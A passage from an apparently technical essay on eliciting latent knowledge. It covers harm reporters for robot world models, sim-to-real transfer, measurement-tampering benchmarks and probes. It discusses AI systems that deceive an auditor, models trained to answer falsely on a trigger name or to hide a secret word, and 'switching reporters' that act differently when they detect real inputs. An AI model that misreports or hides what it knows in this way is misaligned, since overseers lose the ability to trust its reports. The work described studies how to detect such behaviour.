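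The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the colour-only model, which had given six actual spills a probability of 2% or less. The colour-only filter therefore had to block almost anything that might be a pour. In 50 trials with a full bottle, each filter let 14% of the pours through, close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with touch allowed 60% of the pours and the colour-only filter allowed 18%.

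Calibration made an over-optimistic filter over-cautious without giving it any information about the bottle. This trade-off is good for many robots. It would suit the SmartVault less well, because an owner who finds that the reporter rejects most harmless plans will be tempted to raise the threshold.

### What a reporter learns from partial evidence

A full bottle and an empty one can produce the same colour images, so a reporter that sees only those images must give both the same answer. The best answer depends on how often such scenes ended in harm during training. Suppose a fraction $\eta$ of the training scenes with latent state $z$ have the label "harm", and the reporter gives them all the probability $p$. Its mean log loss on these scenes is

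$$-\eta\ln p-(1-\eta)\ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p=\eta$. Every label is correct for its own scene, but the reporter learns an average over everything it cannot see.

The same averaging appears in imitation learning. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) describes a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher sees the goal and always walks towards it. If the goal is equally likely to be at either end, a student that copies the teacher but cannot see that far will learn to choose left or right at random, which the teacher never does.

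For a harm reporter, the average depends on the *base rate* $\pi$, the share of simulated scenes that end in harm. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{harm}\mid z)}{P(\text{safe}\mid z)}=\frac{P(z\mid\text{harm})}{P(z\mid\text{safe})}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

Suppose a warning sign appears in 80% of harmful scenes and 20% of safe ones. If half the simulated scenes are harmful, then 80% of the simulated scenes with the sign are harmful, and the reporter learns to answer 0.80 when the sign is present. But suppose only 2% of real scenes are harmful. Out of 1,000 real scenes, the sign appears in 16 of the 20 harmful ones and 196 of the 980 safe ones, so the correct answer is $16/212$, or about 0.075. The reporter overstates the probability of harm more than tenfold, even though every training label was true.

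| Evidence for harm | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% | Base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (1 to 1) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.075 |
| 100 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| 10,000 to 1 | 0.9999 | 0.9996 | 0.995 |

The base rate hardly matters in the bottom row, where the reporter's input nearly always shows whether harm occurred. An unrealistic proportion of harm in the simulator becomes a problem when the reporter has only weak clues.

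Errors in the other direction are more dangerous. If 2% of simulated scenes are harmful but 20% of real ones are, the reporter estimates a 0.075 probability of harm from the same sign when the correct probability is 0.50. A developer who accepts every plan below 0.10 would approve these plans, and half of them would end in harm. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a model that learns to detect pneumonia from X-rays when 0.1% of patients have it. The following January, the model flags 5% of patients. The true rate is probably even higher, because the model's predictions in doubtful cases still reflect the base rate from before the outbreak.

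Simulator developers have a good reason to make harm common, since a realistic dataset might contain hardly any thefts to learn from. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, note that many medical scores are deliberately trained on more balanced classes than doctors will meet. In the matched pairs used to penalize human simulators, half the scenes contain a theft. If the difference between the two scenes in a pair isn't represented in the latent state, the reporter learns to answer 0.50 for both. A person who knows that thefts are rare would give a better estimate in a real vault, so copying human judgment would improve the reporter's answer.

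### Correcting the base rate

If the developer knows the real base rate, the correction is simple. One method is to weight each training example by its label's real frequency divided by its simulated frequency. When harm falls from 50% to 2%, harmful scenes get a weight of 0.04 and safe scenes a weight of 1.96. The alternative is to leave the reporter as it is and adjust its answer afterwards:

$$\frac{p_{\text{real}}}{1-p_{\text{real}}}=\frac{p_{\text{sim}}}{1-p_{\text{sim}}}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{real}}}{1-\pi_{\text{real}}}\times\frac{1-\pi_{\text{sim}}}{\pi_{\text{sim}}}.$$

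The formula turns 0.80 into 0.075 in the first example and 0.075 into 0.50 in the second. As Flores and colleagues stress, the reporter must output a genuine probability. The hinge-loss classifiers used in several robot filters output a score whose sign matters, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly.

Both methods also assume that harmful and safe scenes each look the same to the reporter in reality as they did in the simulator. Visual differences between simulation and reality can break this assumption, and so can thieves who learn to avoid the warning sign. If the sign becomes rarer among real thefts, the strength of the evidence changes, and adjusting the base rate cannot correct for that. Weighting also cannot create examples of a harm that never occurs in the simulator.

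Often nobody knows the real rate. Lipton and colleagues show how to estimate it without any real labels, by counting how often the classifier raises an alarm. In the example, the sign appears in 80% of harmful scenes and 20% of safe ones. If it appears in 21.2% of real scenes, the real rate $q$ must satisfy

$$0.8q+0.2(1-q)=0.212,$$

which gives $q=0.02$. But 21.2% is very close to the 20% that would appear with no harm at all, so the estimate takes a great many scenes. When the classifier cannot tell harmful scenes from safe ones, the alarm rate is the same whatever the value of $q$, and the method fails. The correction is therefore hardest to obtain for a reporter with weak evidence, which is the kind that needs it most.

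### How much a filter has to refuse

A developer who cannot improve the evidence can still estimate what share of safe actions a cautious filter would refuse. In the maze study, Mootz and colleagues do this by sorting recorded moments into cells with similar latent states and similar actions. If a filter makes one decision per cell, refusing a dangerous action means refusing every safe action in the same cell. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions that fall in a cell with at least one dangerous action.

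Suppose there are three cells. One holds 60 safe actions and no dangerous ones, another holds 30 safe and two dangerous, and the last holds ten safe and eight dangerous. The overlap is 40%. A filter that accepts none of the ten dangerous actions has to refuse everything in the last two cells, including 40 of the 100 safe actions. The general proof uses the same count to show that no filter with one decision per cell can do better on the recorded data.

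The table gives the overlap for the study's three filter designs. The last two columns describe the trained classifiers, again calibrated at 2%. "Block hazards" are actions that are dangerous only because of the movable block in the maze.

| What the labels train | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier on the frozen world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% |
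| The world model as well | 94–96% | 32% | 12% |
| A separate encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% |

The trained classifiers refused far fewer safe actions than the overlap would suggest because they can distinguish states within a cell. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. These figures come from dividing the latent states into 100 cells. With 200 cells, the frozen model's overlap fell to about 85% and the separate encoder's to 37%, and with small enough cells every overlap would be zero. The overlap is therefore useful for ranking latent states when each is divided into the same number of cells.

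Missing information does not explain every refusal either. When Mootz and colleagues gave the same small classifier the full simulator state, including the block's position, it still refused 26% of safe actions, more than the classifier using the separate encoder did. The simulator state contained all the necessary information, but in a form that was harder to learn from.

Calibrating on all harms together can hide a high miss rate for the one kind of harm that the latent state leaves out, as the last column shows. All three filters kept the overall rate of accepted dangers near 2%, as the theory predicts. But the filter on the frozen world model did this by accepting few of the dangers from walls, which it could predict from the ball's position and speed, while accepting 15% of the dangers from the block it could not detect. A simulator makes this easy to check, because the program can remove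 the block, run the same action again and record whether the contact still happens.

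## Transfer from the simulator to the real world

Simulator labels are available only inside the simulator, but a harm reporter trained on them must read latent states computed from real camera images. It may perform worse on these because it depends on cues that only the simulator produces. Roboticists call this loss of performance the sim-to-real gap. A reporter has to work on real inputs before anyone can ask whether it is honest, and the best evidence on whether one trained this way does comes from roboticists' experiments with drones, cars and robot arms.

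### How simulator-specific cues get into a reporter

A hand-built simulator reuses a few textures, lamps and object models, so a surface that has nothing to do with danger can still correlate with it. If all the obstacles in a simulated corridor are wooden crates, wood grain predicts a collision as well as the obstacle itself does, and the training loss doesn't favor either cue.

Scripted behaviour has a similar effect. *Real-time Prediction of Intermediate-Horizon Automotive Collision Risk* (Wulfe, Hartong-Redden and colleagues, 2018) uses simulated highway traffic to train a network that predicts crashes 10 to 20 seconds ahead. The simulated cars follow standard formulas for acceleration and lane changes, and crashes happen because drivers react late or stop paying attention. Every tenth of a second, an attentive driver has a 5% chance of becoming inattentive, and an inattentive one has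 a 30% chance of recovering. The average lapse therefore lasts about a third of a second, and a five-second lapse practically never happens. A network trained on this traffic learns crash patterns that may differ from those of drivers reading text messages.

The placement of hazards can be just as distinctive. Crashes were rare even in simulation, so Wulfe and colleagues ran a search that kept shifting the starting scenes towards those that ended in a crash within the chosen window, which excluded the first ten seconds. The search converged on scenes in which an attentive driver starts out slower than the car in front, speeds up, and then loses attention. In such data, a slow, attentive start is a sign of danger. To offset this, they weighted each scene by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the altered one. The weights remove the distortion from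 the search, but not any distortion already in the original distribution.

Errors in contact physics are harder to deal with because they can change the label. In *CLASH* (2026), a robot arm strikes one block with another. A collision model fine-tuned on a few real impacts predicted the result more accurately than MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine that leaves out some of the effects involved. A label such as "the knock tips the vase over" can therefore be true in the simulator but false for the same knock on a real table.

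### What domain randomization can remove

Domain randomization makes accidental cues useless by varying them. Let $\xi$ stand for appearance settings such as textures and lighting, and let $z(s,\xi)$ be the latent state that results when the simulator renders the state $s$ with those settings. Training then looks for the reporter that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\,\ell\big(R(z(s,\xi)),\,g(s)\big)\,\big].$$

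The program chooses $\xi$ without regard to the label, so wood grain appears on open floors as often as on obstacles and no longer predicts the label. The reporter also has to answer correctly across a wide range of appearances. Sadeghi and Levine (2016) argue in *CAD2RL* that a wider range is more likely to include what real buildings look like, even if none of the simulated ones is realistic.

Visual randomization works only for settings that somebody thought to vary. For example, the stolen diamond's missing shadow remains a perfect cue however the textures and lighting change. Changing the look of the walls also doesn't add memory chips to a simulator that has none. Therefore, no amount of visual randomization rules out a simulator-model reporter, which reasons by the simulator's own rules.

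A developer can also randomize friction, mass and other physical quantities. These quantities affect whether the harm happens, so the reporter has to infer them from its input instead of learning to ignore them.

### CAD2RL: flight without real training images

Sadeghi and Levine trained a collision predictor on images of nine simulated hallways, with random textures, lighting and furniture, and then used it to fly a real quadrotor. The training data included no real hallway images. The predictor divides each camera image into a 41 by 41 grid and scores the direction through each cell.

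The labels came in two stages. In the first, the program cast a ray one metre long in each direction and recorded whether it hit something. This is a crude label, because a drone may be able to turn away from a wall less than a metre ahead, or may fly into a dead end that looks open. In the second stage, the program simulated flying in each direction for a few steps and scored every step by

$$\min\Big(1,\ \frac{d-\rho}{\tau-\rho}\Big),$$

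where $d$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle, $\rho$ is the drone's radius and $\tau$ is a distance beyond which extra room earns nothing. A collision scored zero and ended the flight. The network learned to predict the sum of these scores, with later steps counting for less, and the drone flew in the direction with the highest prediction.

Sadeghi and Levine compared this network with one that had only the first stage of training, in two university buildings.

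| Building | Training labels | Distance flown | Collisions | Metres per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cory Hall | Rays only | 162 m | 13 | 12.5 |
| Cory Hall | Rays, then simulated flight | 164 m | 6 | 27.3 |
| Sutardja Dai Hall | Rays only | 53 m | 7 | 7.6 |
| Sutardja Dai Hall | Rays, then simulated flight | 55 m | 4 | 13.7 |

Both networks were trained entirely in the simulator, so the table compares two kinds of simulator label, not simulated and real training data. The better label cut collisions from 20 to 10 over similar distances, but with counts this small, two equally good networks would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten. The flights show that a collision predictor trained only on simulated hallways can work in a real building, though not yet well, with one collision every 14 to 27 metres.

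To find out whether randomization was responsible, Sadeghi and Levine used a task they could score more precisely. They took 620 images in five real hallways with a camera that also measures depth, and used the depth readings as ground truth for which parts of each image were open space. They then trained the same network on four sets of simulated images of equal size. The first two sets had fixed textures and lighting, one showing three hallways and the other all nine. The third showed the same nine with random textures and lighting. The fourth came from a realistic 3D reconstruction of Cory Hall, where some of the test images were taken.

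The network trained on randomized images was the most accurate and beat the one trained on the reconstruction by a wide margin. The two nine-hallway sets give the cleanest comparison, since they differ only in textures and lighting. The result for the reconstruction is more surprising but harder to interpret, because that set covered only one hallway and so had less variety of every kind.

In another flight, the drone crashed into a glass door that reflected the hallway behind it. The training hallways had contained nothing like it.

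### Adding real data

Glass doors caused crashes again three years later, when Kang, Belkhale and colleagues (2019) flew a 27-gram quadcopter in *Generalization through Simulation*. Their simulator used 3D scans of real buildings but modeled the drone as a point that moves exactly as commanded, whereas the real one drifts noticeably in moving air. They collected 17 million data points in simulation and 14,000 in one hour of real flight along a single hallway.

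Kang and colleagues first trained a network on simulated collisions. They kept its image-processing layers frozen and trained new layers on the real flights to predict collisions over the next three seconds from the image and the planned turns. They tested several versions, with five attempts each, in a straight hallway that was missing from the real data.

| Source of the image layers | Later training on real flights | Share of hallway covered |
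|---|---|---|
| Simulated collisions | None | 19% |
| Simulated collisions | Whole original network | 7% |
| Real flights | New predictor trained from scratch | 9% |
| Labelled internet photographs | New layers only | 11% |
| Reconstruction of simulated images | New layers only | 24% |
| Simulated collisions | New layers only | 100% |

Fine-tuning the whole simulation-trained network made its performance worse, probably because the network overfitted to one hour of data from one hallway. The last two rows are more relevant to harm reporters. Both versions learned from simulated images, but only the one whose image layers had learned from collisions reached the end of the hallway. The network seems to have learned from collision labels which visual features matter for collisions, and those features carried over to real images.

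The glass doors caused a different kind of failure from a misleading texture. Kang and colleagues report that many glass doors in their simulator were passable because the scans had not captured them as solid. The collision labels for those doors were correct about the simulated world, so the policy could learn from them that a drone can fly through glass. This is probably the closest example in these experiments to a simulator-model reporter making a mistake in a real building. A person labelling the same footage would usually have recognized a door, so copying human judgment would have been safer here.

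Another way to narrow the gap is to remove appearance from the predictor's input. In *Spatio-Temporal Scene-Graph Embedding for Autonomous Vehicle Collision Prediction*, Malawade, Yu and colleagues (2021) turned each frame of driving footage into a graph whose nodes are cars, lanes and other objects. The edges record relations such as "within seven feet" or "in the left lane". They trained their predictor on lane changes from the CARLA driving simulator and tested it on 571 real lane changes without further training.

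Malawade and colleagues scored the models by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for guessing. On the real clips, the graph-based model averaged 0.327, compared with about 0.53 on the simulated clips, and a network that worked directly from pixels averaged 0.060. The study shows that a predictor can transfer when its input leaves out textures and lighting. It does not test labels from simulator state, because human annotators labelled both the simulated and the real clips. Malawade and colleagues left their harder dashcam footage out of the transfer test because they expected poor results on manoeuvres that the simulated clips did not contain.

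Wulfe and colleagues tried to make the network respond the same way to simulated and real traffic. They trained a second network to classify data as simulated or real from the predictor's internal features, and penalized the predictor whenever the second network was correct. In principle this could also work against a switching reporter, which has to distinguish simulated scenes from real ones to treat them differently. When the task was to predict near misses in real highway data, simulated data helped if there were few real examples of danger. But once there were more, the network trained on real data alone did best, because forcing the features of the two kinds of traffic to be similar had begun to remove useful information.

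### Where transfer stands in 2025 and 2026

Recent drones fly well in real forests using collision predictors trained in simulation. *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests* (Del Cola, Karjalainen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that resembles a world model with a harm reporter. An encoder trained on synthetic images compresses each depth image into 128 numbers. A second network, also trained in simulation, uses those numbers and the drone's speed and orientation to estimate the probability of a collision for each of 256 short manoeuvres.

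The drone completed all 15 flights in moderately dense and dense forest, and 12 of 15 in very dense underbrush. The previous baseline completed 5 of 15 comparable missions. A separate geometric safety check also blocked dangerous manoeuvres, so the flights do not measure the predictor by itself.

The depth camera explains much of this success. Depth images contain no bark, paint or shadows, and simulators reproduce shapes more faithfully than surfaces. Depth images do have faults, such as missing pixels around thin branches, which Del Cola and colleagues fill in from neighbouring pixels before encoding. *Anticipatory Risk-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe Flight Through Dynamic Clutter* (2026) follows the same approach, training an encoder to predict simulated collisions in the near future and filtering real depth readings until they resemble the clean simulated ones. Its drone flew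 through a forest and between stacked boxes after training without real data or domain randomization.

Robots still have trouble with unfamiliar objects. The drone in *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026) flew with a policy that was trained in simulation and chooses actions directly instead of reporting harm. It succeeded in 14 of 17 real flights across three arenas. It had almost no difficulty on courses made up mainly of poles but did worse among plants, screens and block towers. The ground robot in *Robust Scene Transfer for PointGoal Navigation via Privileged Sensor Guided Contrastive Learning* (2026), which relies on an ordinary colour camera, reached its goal in 60% of indoor trials and 40% of outdoor ones. Most of its failures were collisions with kinds of obstacle missing from its training, such as a small kerb.

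Transfer is much weaker for failures more complicated than hitting something. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model, which takes images and text, to detect whether a robot's plan or action had failed. They used a program to create simulated failures by altering successful runs, for example by leaving the gripper open, so they knew the correct label for every run. For real failures, they took recordings of successful robots and changed the instruction or replaced the final image with the first. The table shows accuracy on simulated runs and on three sets of real ones.

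| Training data | Simulated runs | RoboFail (real) | UR5-Fail (real) | RoboVQA (real) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failure training | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Simulated failures | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Real recordings | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Training on simulated failures alone raised accuracy by 17 points in the simulator, but barely changed it on two of the real sets and lowered it by nine points on the third. Training on real recordings alone was not much better, presumably because the test robots and cameras differed from those in the recordings. Combining the two improved every score, but the combined set also contained more data than either source, so the improvement may not be due only to variety.

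Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *I-FailSense*, tested a design closer to a harm reporter, with small classifiers attached to the internal layers of a vision-language model. The classifiers judge whether a robot carried out its instruction. Half the training examples pair a successful run with the wrong instruction, so the label comes from the pairing and not from simulator state. After training in simulation, the system was right in about 90% of simulated cases. In real cases, it was right in only 56% with one camera view and 62% with two, compared with 50% for guessing.

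Retraining only the classifiers on real examples raised the two real scores to 71% and 74%. Retraining them on simulated and real examples together gave 66% and 68%, so adding the simulated data lowered both scores. Pacaud and colleagues found the opposite. One possible reason is that they adapted the language model itself to both kinds of data, whereas the small classifiers here used features from a model adapted only to the simulator.

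The system had done much better when it moved from one simulator to another, where it detected 89% of failures. That test set contained only failures, though, so a system that always answered "failure" would have scored 100%.

Many developers now use simulators for the dangerous examples and real recordings for everything else. *Learned Perceptive Forward Dynamics Model for Safe and Platform-aware Robotic Navigation* (2025) does this for a four-legged robot. Its network predicts a latent state for each moment of a planned walk, and a separate output uses that state to predict the risk of failure. The simulator provides examples of falls and crashes that would damage a real robot. The real recordings cover only safe paths, but they correct biases and include snow and soft vegetation, which rigid-body simulators leave out.

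This division of labour could create a new shortcut. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 simulated runs, half of them failures, and 10,000 real runs, all safe. A reporter that answers "safe" whenever the input looks real gets every real run right, so training never penalizes it for doing this. It is a switching reporter that assumes every real run is safe instead of reporting what a human would believe. If the developer added a few real failures that are inexpensive to stage, such as slow falls onto a mat, training would at least penalize the shortcut.

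A learned video model can produce failures that already look real. *FailureGen* (2026) uses one to transfer the motion of a failed run into recordings of successful runs on a two-armed industrial robot. A detector trained on 66 real episodes found 28 of 36 real failures, and it found 33 when 75 generated clips were added to its training data. The label for each generated clip comes from the copied motion, so it is right only if the clip shows that motion failing.

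World models do not always distinguish success from failure. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) tested a published robot world model on simulated drawers and doors. The model's predicted success values ranked a successful run above a failed one only 63% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Further training on a broader set of examples raised this to 84%.

### When the world model imagines safety

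A reporter that reads an over-optimistic forecast will report that a dangerous plan is safe, even if it translates the latent state perfectly. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model trained on images of a simulated car that had to avoid two regions. The training data did not show what happened inside one of them. When the model forecast a drive into that region, the car jumped to a safe place elsewhere in the next imagined frame. A safety filter built on this forecast learned to treat entering the region as safe.

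Looking for strange latent states doesn't solve this, because the imagined state after the jump is perfectly ordinary. The suspicious part is the transition. Seo and colleagues therefore trained a group of $K$ networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. If $\hat f_k$ is the distribution that network $k$ predicts and $H$ is a measure of entropy, the uncertainty is

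$$u = H\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k}\hat f_k\Big)-\frac1K\sum_{k}H(\hat f_k).$$

When the outcome is random but familiar, the networks predict the same broad distribution, so the two terms are equal and $u$ is zero. When each network is confident of a different outcome, $u$ is large. The filter treats any transition whose $u$ exceeds a threshold as a failure. Seo and colleagues set the threshold on held-out runs so that familiar transitions rarely exceed it.

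In a test where the training data contained no failures, this method recognized 95% of the unsafe states, while a method that looked only for unusual latent states recognized 56%. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the 95% to 43%.

Seo and colleagues also simulated a robot arm that has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The robot failed in 41% of 1,000 trials without a filter, 30% with an ordinary latent filter and 20% with the uncertainty-aware one. The uncertainty-aware filter was safer because it intervened much more often, overriding 38% of actions compared with 7% for the ordinary filter. It also left 8% of the tasks unfinished instead of 1%. In a test with a real robot playing Jenga, they replayed 50 action sequences that had previously brought down the tower, and the uncertainty-aware filter again prevented more falls.

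The statistical guarantee limits false alarms on familiar transitions, but not how many unfamiliar transitions the filter misses. Seo and colleagues note that a forecast can be wrong even when the transition is familiar. They also transferred nothing from a simulator to the real world, since the real robot had its own real-world training data.

For eliciting latent knowledge, the method covers only half of the problem, because it detects only situations that the world model has not learned about. In the memory attack on the SmartVault's camera, the world model has learned the effect from real footage, so the networks' predictions would agree and $u$ would be low, even though the reporter was never trained on such a case. A developer could look for disagreement among several reporters instead, but reporters trained in the same simulator may all give the same wrong answer.

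### Why a safe flight does not identify the reporter

Almost all these experiments concern collisions, dropped objects and other failures that anyone watching can see. On such scenes a human simulator gives the same answers as a direct translator, because people's beliefs about them are correct. A switching reporter that copies human belief on real footage would guide a flight through the forest just as safely. Successful transfer is therefore good evidence that a reporter doesn't rely on visual details such as wood grain or missing shadows, but it doesn't show whether the reporter would reveal something that people have missed. Failed transfer is also ambiguous, since a reporter that translates simulated scenes honestly may misread real images.

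An experiment could tell the reporters apart by training on simulator labels alone and then testing on real scenes that people misjudge. A physical version of the SmartVault would be enough. Someone removes an object while the camera replays old footage, and a hidden scale under the pedestal shows that it is gone. Raters who see the footage and the list of actions should believe the object is still there. The world model should also correctly predict that the pedestal will be empty when the live picture returns, which is evidence that it represents the theft.

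The developer would stage some tricks that the simulator had included and others whose causes it lacked. A direct translator reports both kinds, while a simulator-model reporter should catch only the first. A reporter that handles ordinary real scenes correctly but misses both kinds is probably copying people. If it also catches the simulated versions of the tricks it misses in the real vault, it is probably a switching reporter.

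## How reporters behave, and can be tested, without ground truth

Nobody can check a deployed reporter against the truth, because its owner does not know whether the diamond is in the vault and relies on the reporter to find out. Researchers therefore run stand-in experiments in which they know the truth, hide it during training and then use it to score the result. Many of these experiments use language models and short texts instead of robots and cameras, because texts with known answers are easy to produce.

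### A vault made of Python code

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the SmartVault into short Python programs. Each program creates a vault, a list holding one Diamond object. A "protector" then takes one to four actions and a "robber" three to five. They may remove objects, add decoys or rewrite the functions that describe the vault. The diamond is safe if the list still contains a Diamond object at the end. Python is the simulator, and this rule determines the simulator label.

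Three printed measurements replace the camera. They show the shine of the shiniest object, the hardness of the hardest one and a text description of the vault. Suppose one action adds a rock as hard as a diamond, two others rewrite the functions for shine and description, and the robber then takes the diamond. All three measurements still indicate a diamond. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive, as opposed to a real positive, where the diamond is still there.

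The world model is a small language model that reads a program, without running it, and predicts the three measurements. The reporter is usually a probe, a simple classifier trained on the language model's internal state. The training programs come in two parts:

| Part | Programs | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 5,000 | Half with the diamond, half without; no tampering |
| Untrusted | 20,000 | 40% real positives, 10% fake positives, 35% with all measurements negative, 15% with measurements that disagree |

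Trusted programs use only 29 easy action templates, which never produce a false "diamond" reading. Untrusted programs also use 76 harder templates. The trusted programs represent cases that people understand well enough to label correctly, and the untrusted programs represent the rest.

The score is the probability that a reporter $R$ rates a random real positive above a random fake one,

$$\Pr\big(R(x_{\text{real}})>R(x_{\text{fake}})\big),$$

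so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect reporter scores 1. The scoring set leaves out programs in which the diamond is safe but some measurement would have been positive without it. A detector of tampering can therefore score as well as a detector of missing diamonds. A harm reporter would have to know the difference, since someone may hack a camera and steal nothing.

### What true labels add

The best method that didn't use the hidden labels trains a probe to detect evidence of tampering. In 15% of untrusted programs, the measurements disagree, which is a clear sign of interference, and the probe is trained to distinguish these programs from trusted ones. This works if botched and successful tampering look alike in the latent state.

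Three other methods also beat the simple baselines of fine-tuning the model on only the trusted labels or only the measurements. "Dirtiness" probing separates trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives look stranger than real ones. Probing after concept erasure removes the direction in the latent state that separates positive from negative measurements, then trains a probe on the trusted labels. Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the model to predict whether all the measurements are positive, but leaves out untrusted programs whose measurements are all positive.

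| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Probing for evidence of tampering | 0.93 |
| Dirtiness probing | 0.91 |
| Probing after concept erasure | above 0.89 |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | 0.89 |

To set a ceiling, Roger and colleagues trained a probe on the true labels of untrusted programs. They say in one place that no method comes close to this ceiling and in another that four do. The best method scored 0.93 and no score can exceed 1, so true labels can have added at most 0.07. Even a gap this small could matter, because a score of 0.93 means ranking 7% of pairs wrongly. If the ceiling were 0.99, true labels would reduce this to 1%.

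The gap may be even smaller than this. When Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) retrained the tampering probe in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, it scored 0.985, which leaves almost no room for true labels to improve on it. They suspect that random differences in training the world model explain the improvement, and warn against comparing the two sets of results directly.

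True labels mattered more in another of the benchmark's datasets, a set of stories about an AI system with a profit target. In some stories the system plans to deceive the auditor instead of earning the money. The labels treated as true are GPT-4's answers about whether the money is in the bank. A probe trained on them was nearly perfect, while the tampering probe scored 0.86 in the original study and 0.961 in the later one. In a third dataset, where the task is to spot faulty code that passes its tests, even training on true labels gave low scores, probably because the model didn't represent which programs were faulty.

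This ceiling is too optimistic a forecast for simulator labels, because the probe was trained and tested on the same kinds of tampering. A harm reporter learns from true labels in the simulator but has to work outside it. The closest comparison in the benchmark is a probe trained on the trusted labels, which are all correct, and tested on untrusted cases. On the profit stories, such probes scored well below 0.5, which is worse than guessing and means they usually rated faked profits above real ones. However, the trusted stories contained no successful deception, so training didn't penalize a probe for predicting the auditor's verdict. A simulator can supply cases where deception succeeds.

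Some of the success on the diamond programs may come from incidental features of the programs. Roger and colleagues made the programs unreadable to people by replacing Python's keywords and other common words with random letters, and the scores hardly changed. They take this as a hint that the models mostly find patterns that do not depend on knowing Python. Programs generated from templates could easily contain patterns that real tampering lacks.

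They also set an alarm threshold without labels, by fitting two bell curves to the probe's scores on programs with positive measurements and assuming that the lower curve represented the fakes. A threshold meant to let 5% of fakes through let through 3.8% for the tampering probe and 3.5% for the dirtiness probe. The conformal threshold used for robot filters requires a set of known failures. But a fifth of the positives in the training data were fakes, and if only one real plan in a thousand were harmful, the harmful plans would probably not form a visible second curve.

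### Training two reporters to disagree

ACE, a method from Daniels and colleagues, is designed to learn two concepts that agree on every labelled example. It trains two classifiers to match all the labels but disagree on some unlabelled examples from the new distribution.

In the vault, the two concepts are "the diamond is there" and "the measurements indicate a diamond". If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to "yes", ACE finds the $k$ unlabelled programs for which $(1-p_1)\,p_2$ is largest. These are the programs where the first classifier already leans towards "no" and the second towards "yes". Training pushes both classifiers further in those directions, and ACE then repeats the selection. The developer sets $k$ by guessing the smallest share of cases on which the concepts differ.

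On the diamond programs, ACE came within one percentage point of the tampering probe without using any measurements from the untrusted programs. Not needing them matters if a competent thief leaves no contradictory measurements. But the developer's guess at the share of fakes, 10%, was close to the true share. In tests on other datasets, Daniels and colleagues found that ACE did badly when the guess was too high.

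A developer could use simulator runs as the labelled examples and real footage as the unlabelled ones. One classifier might then learn direct translation and the other human belief or the simulator's rules. A few real cases with known outcomes would be enough to choose between them. However, Daniels and colleagues warn that the classifiers may learn to disagree about something irrelevant. For example, one might answer "safe" whenever the real footage contains camera noise, and neither classifier would then be the one the developer wants.

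### From easy questions to hard ones

Training on simulator labels reflects a more general hope that a model trained on questions with reliable answers will also answer truthfully where nobody can check. The evidence is mixed. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) finds that language models trained on easy questions closed 70–100% of the gap between a model with no labels and one trained on hard questions. The benefit may begin to shrink when the test questions are much harder. All the test questions had reliable human answers, which a model may have memorized.

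Chess is closer to a simulator, because the correct solution to a puzzle does not depend on anyone's opinion. One experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) trained models on correct solutions to puzzles with a difficulty rating of 900 or less. The training improved their answers to easy puzzles, but on puzzles rated above 2000 they did about as well as models without it, or slightly worse.

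*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) has a more encouraging result. The experimenters trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". The best probe recovered 75% of the accuracy gap between truthful and untruthful settings, even though the model's own answers were wrong. Probes on later layers were more likely to follow the model's false output. A developer should therefore try attaching the reporter to several layers of the world model, because the last layers may mainly represent what the camera will show.

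The study also tested anomaly detection, which scored 0.95 on the same scale at flagging untruthful answers. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a similar idea. A developer uses cases without tampering to find the normal reason why the predicted footage shows a diamond, then checks whether that reason still applies to a new plan. But if all the normal cases came from a simulator, a crude detector might flag every real scene as abnormal.

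The 0.95 should also be read with some caution. EleutherAI, a research group working on such detectors, points out that a detector can score perfectly on the original task just by noticing which name is in the prompt. The group has since built a harder version with many Alice-like and Bob-like names, none of which appears in both the trusted data and the test. A real trigger, such as slightly cleaner images in the simulator, would be less obvious than a name.

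Language models can also hide something that never appears in their instructions. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They recovered the word both by reading the model's internal state and by methods that use only its replies. The secret was a single word and the model constantly hinted at it, so it was probably much easier to extract than knowledge of a theft that leaves the footage unchanged.

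### When something else stands out more than the truth

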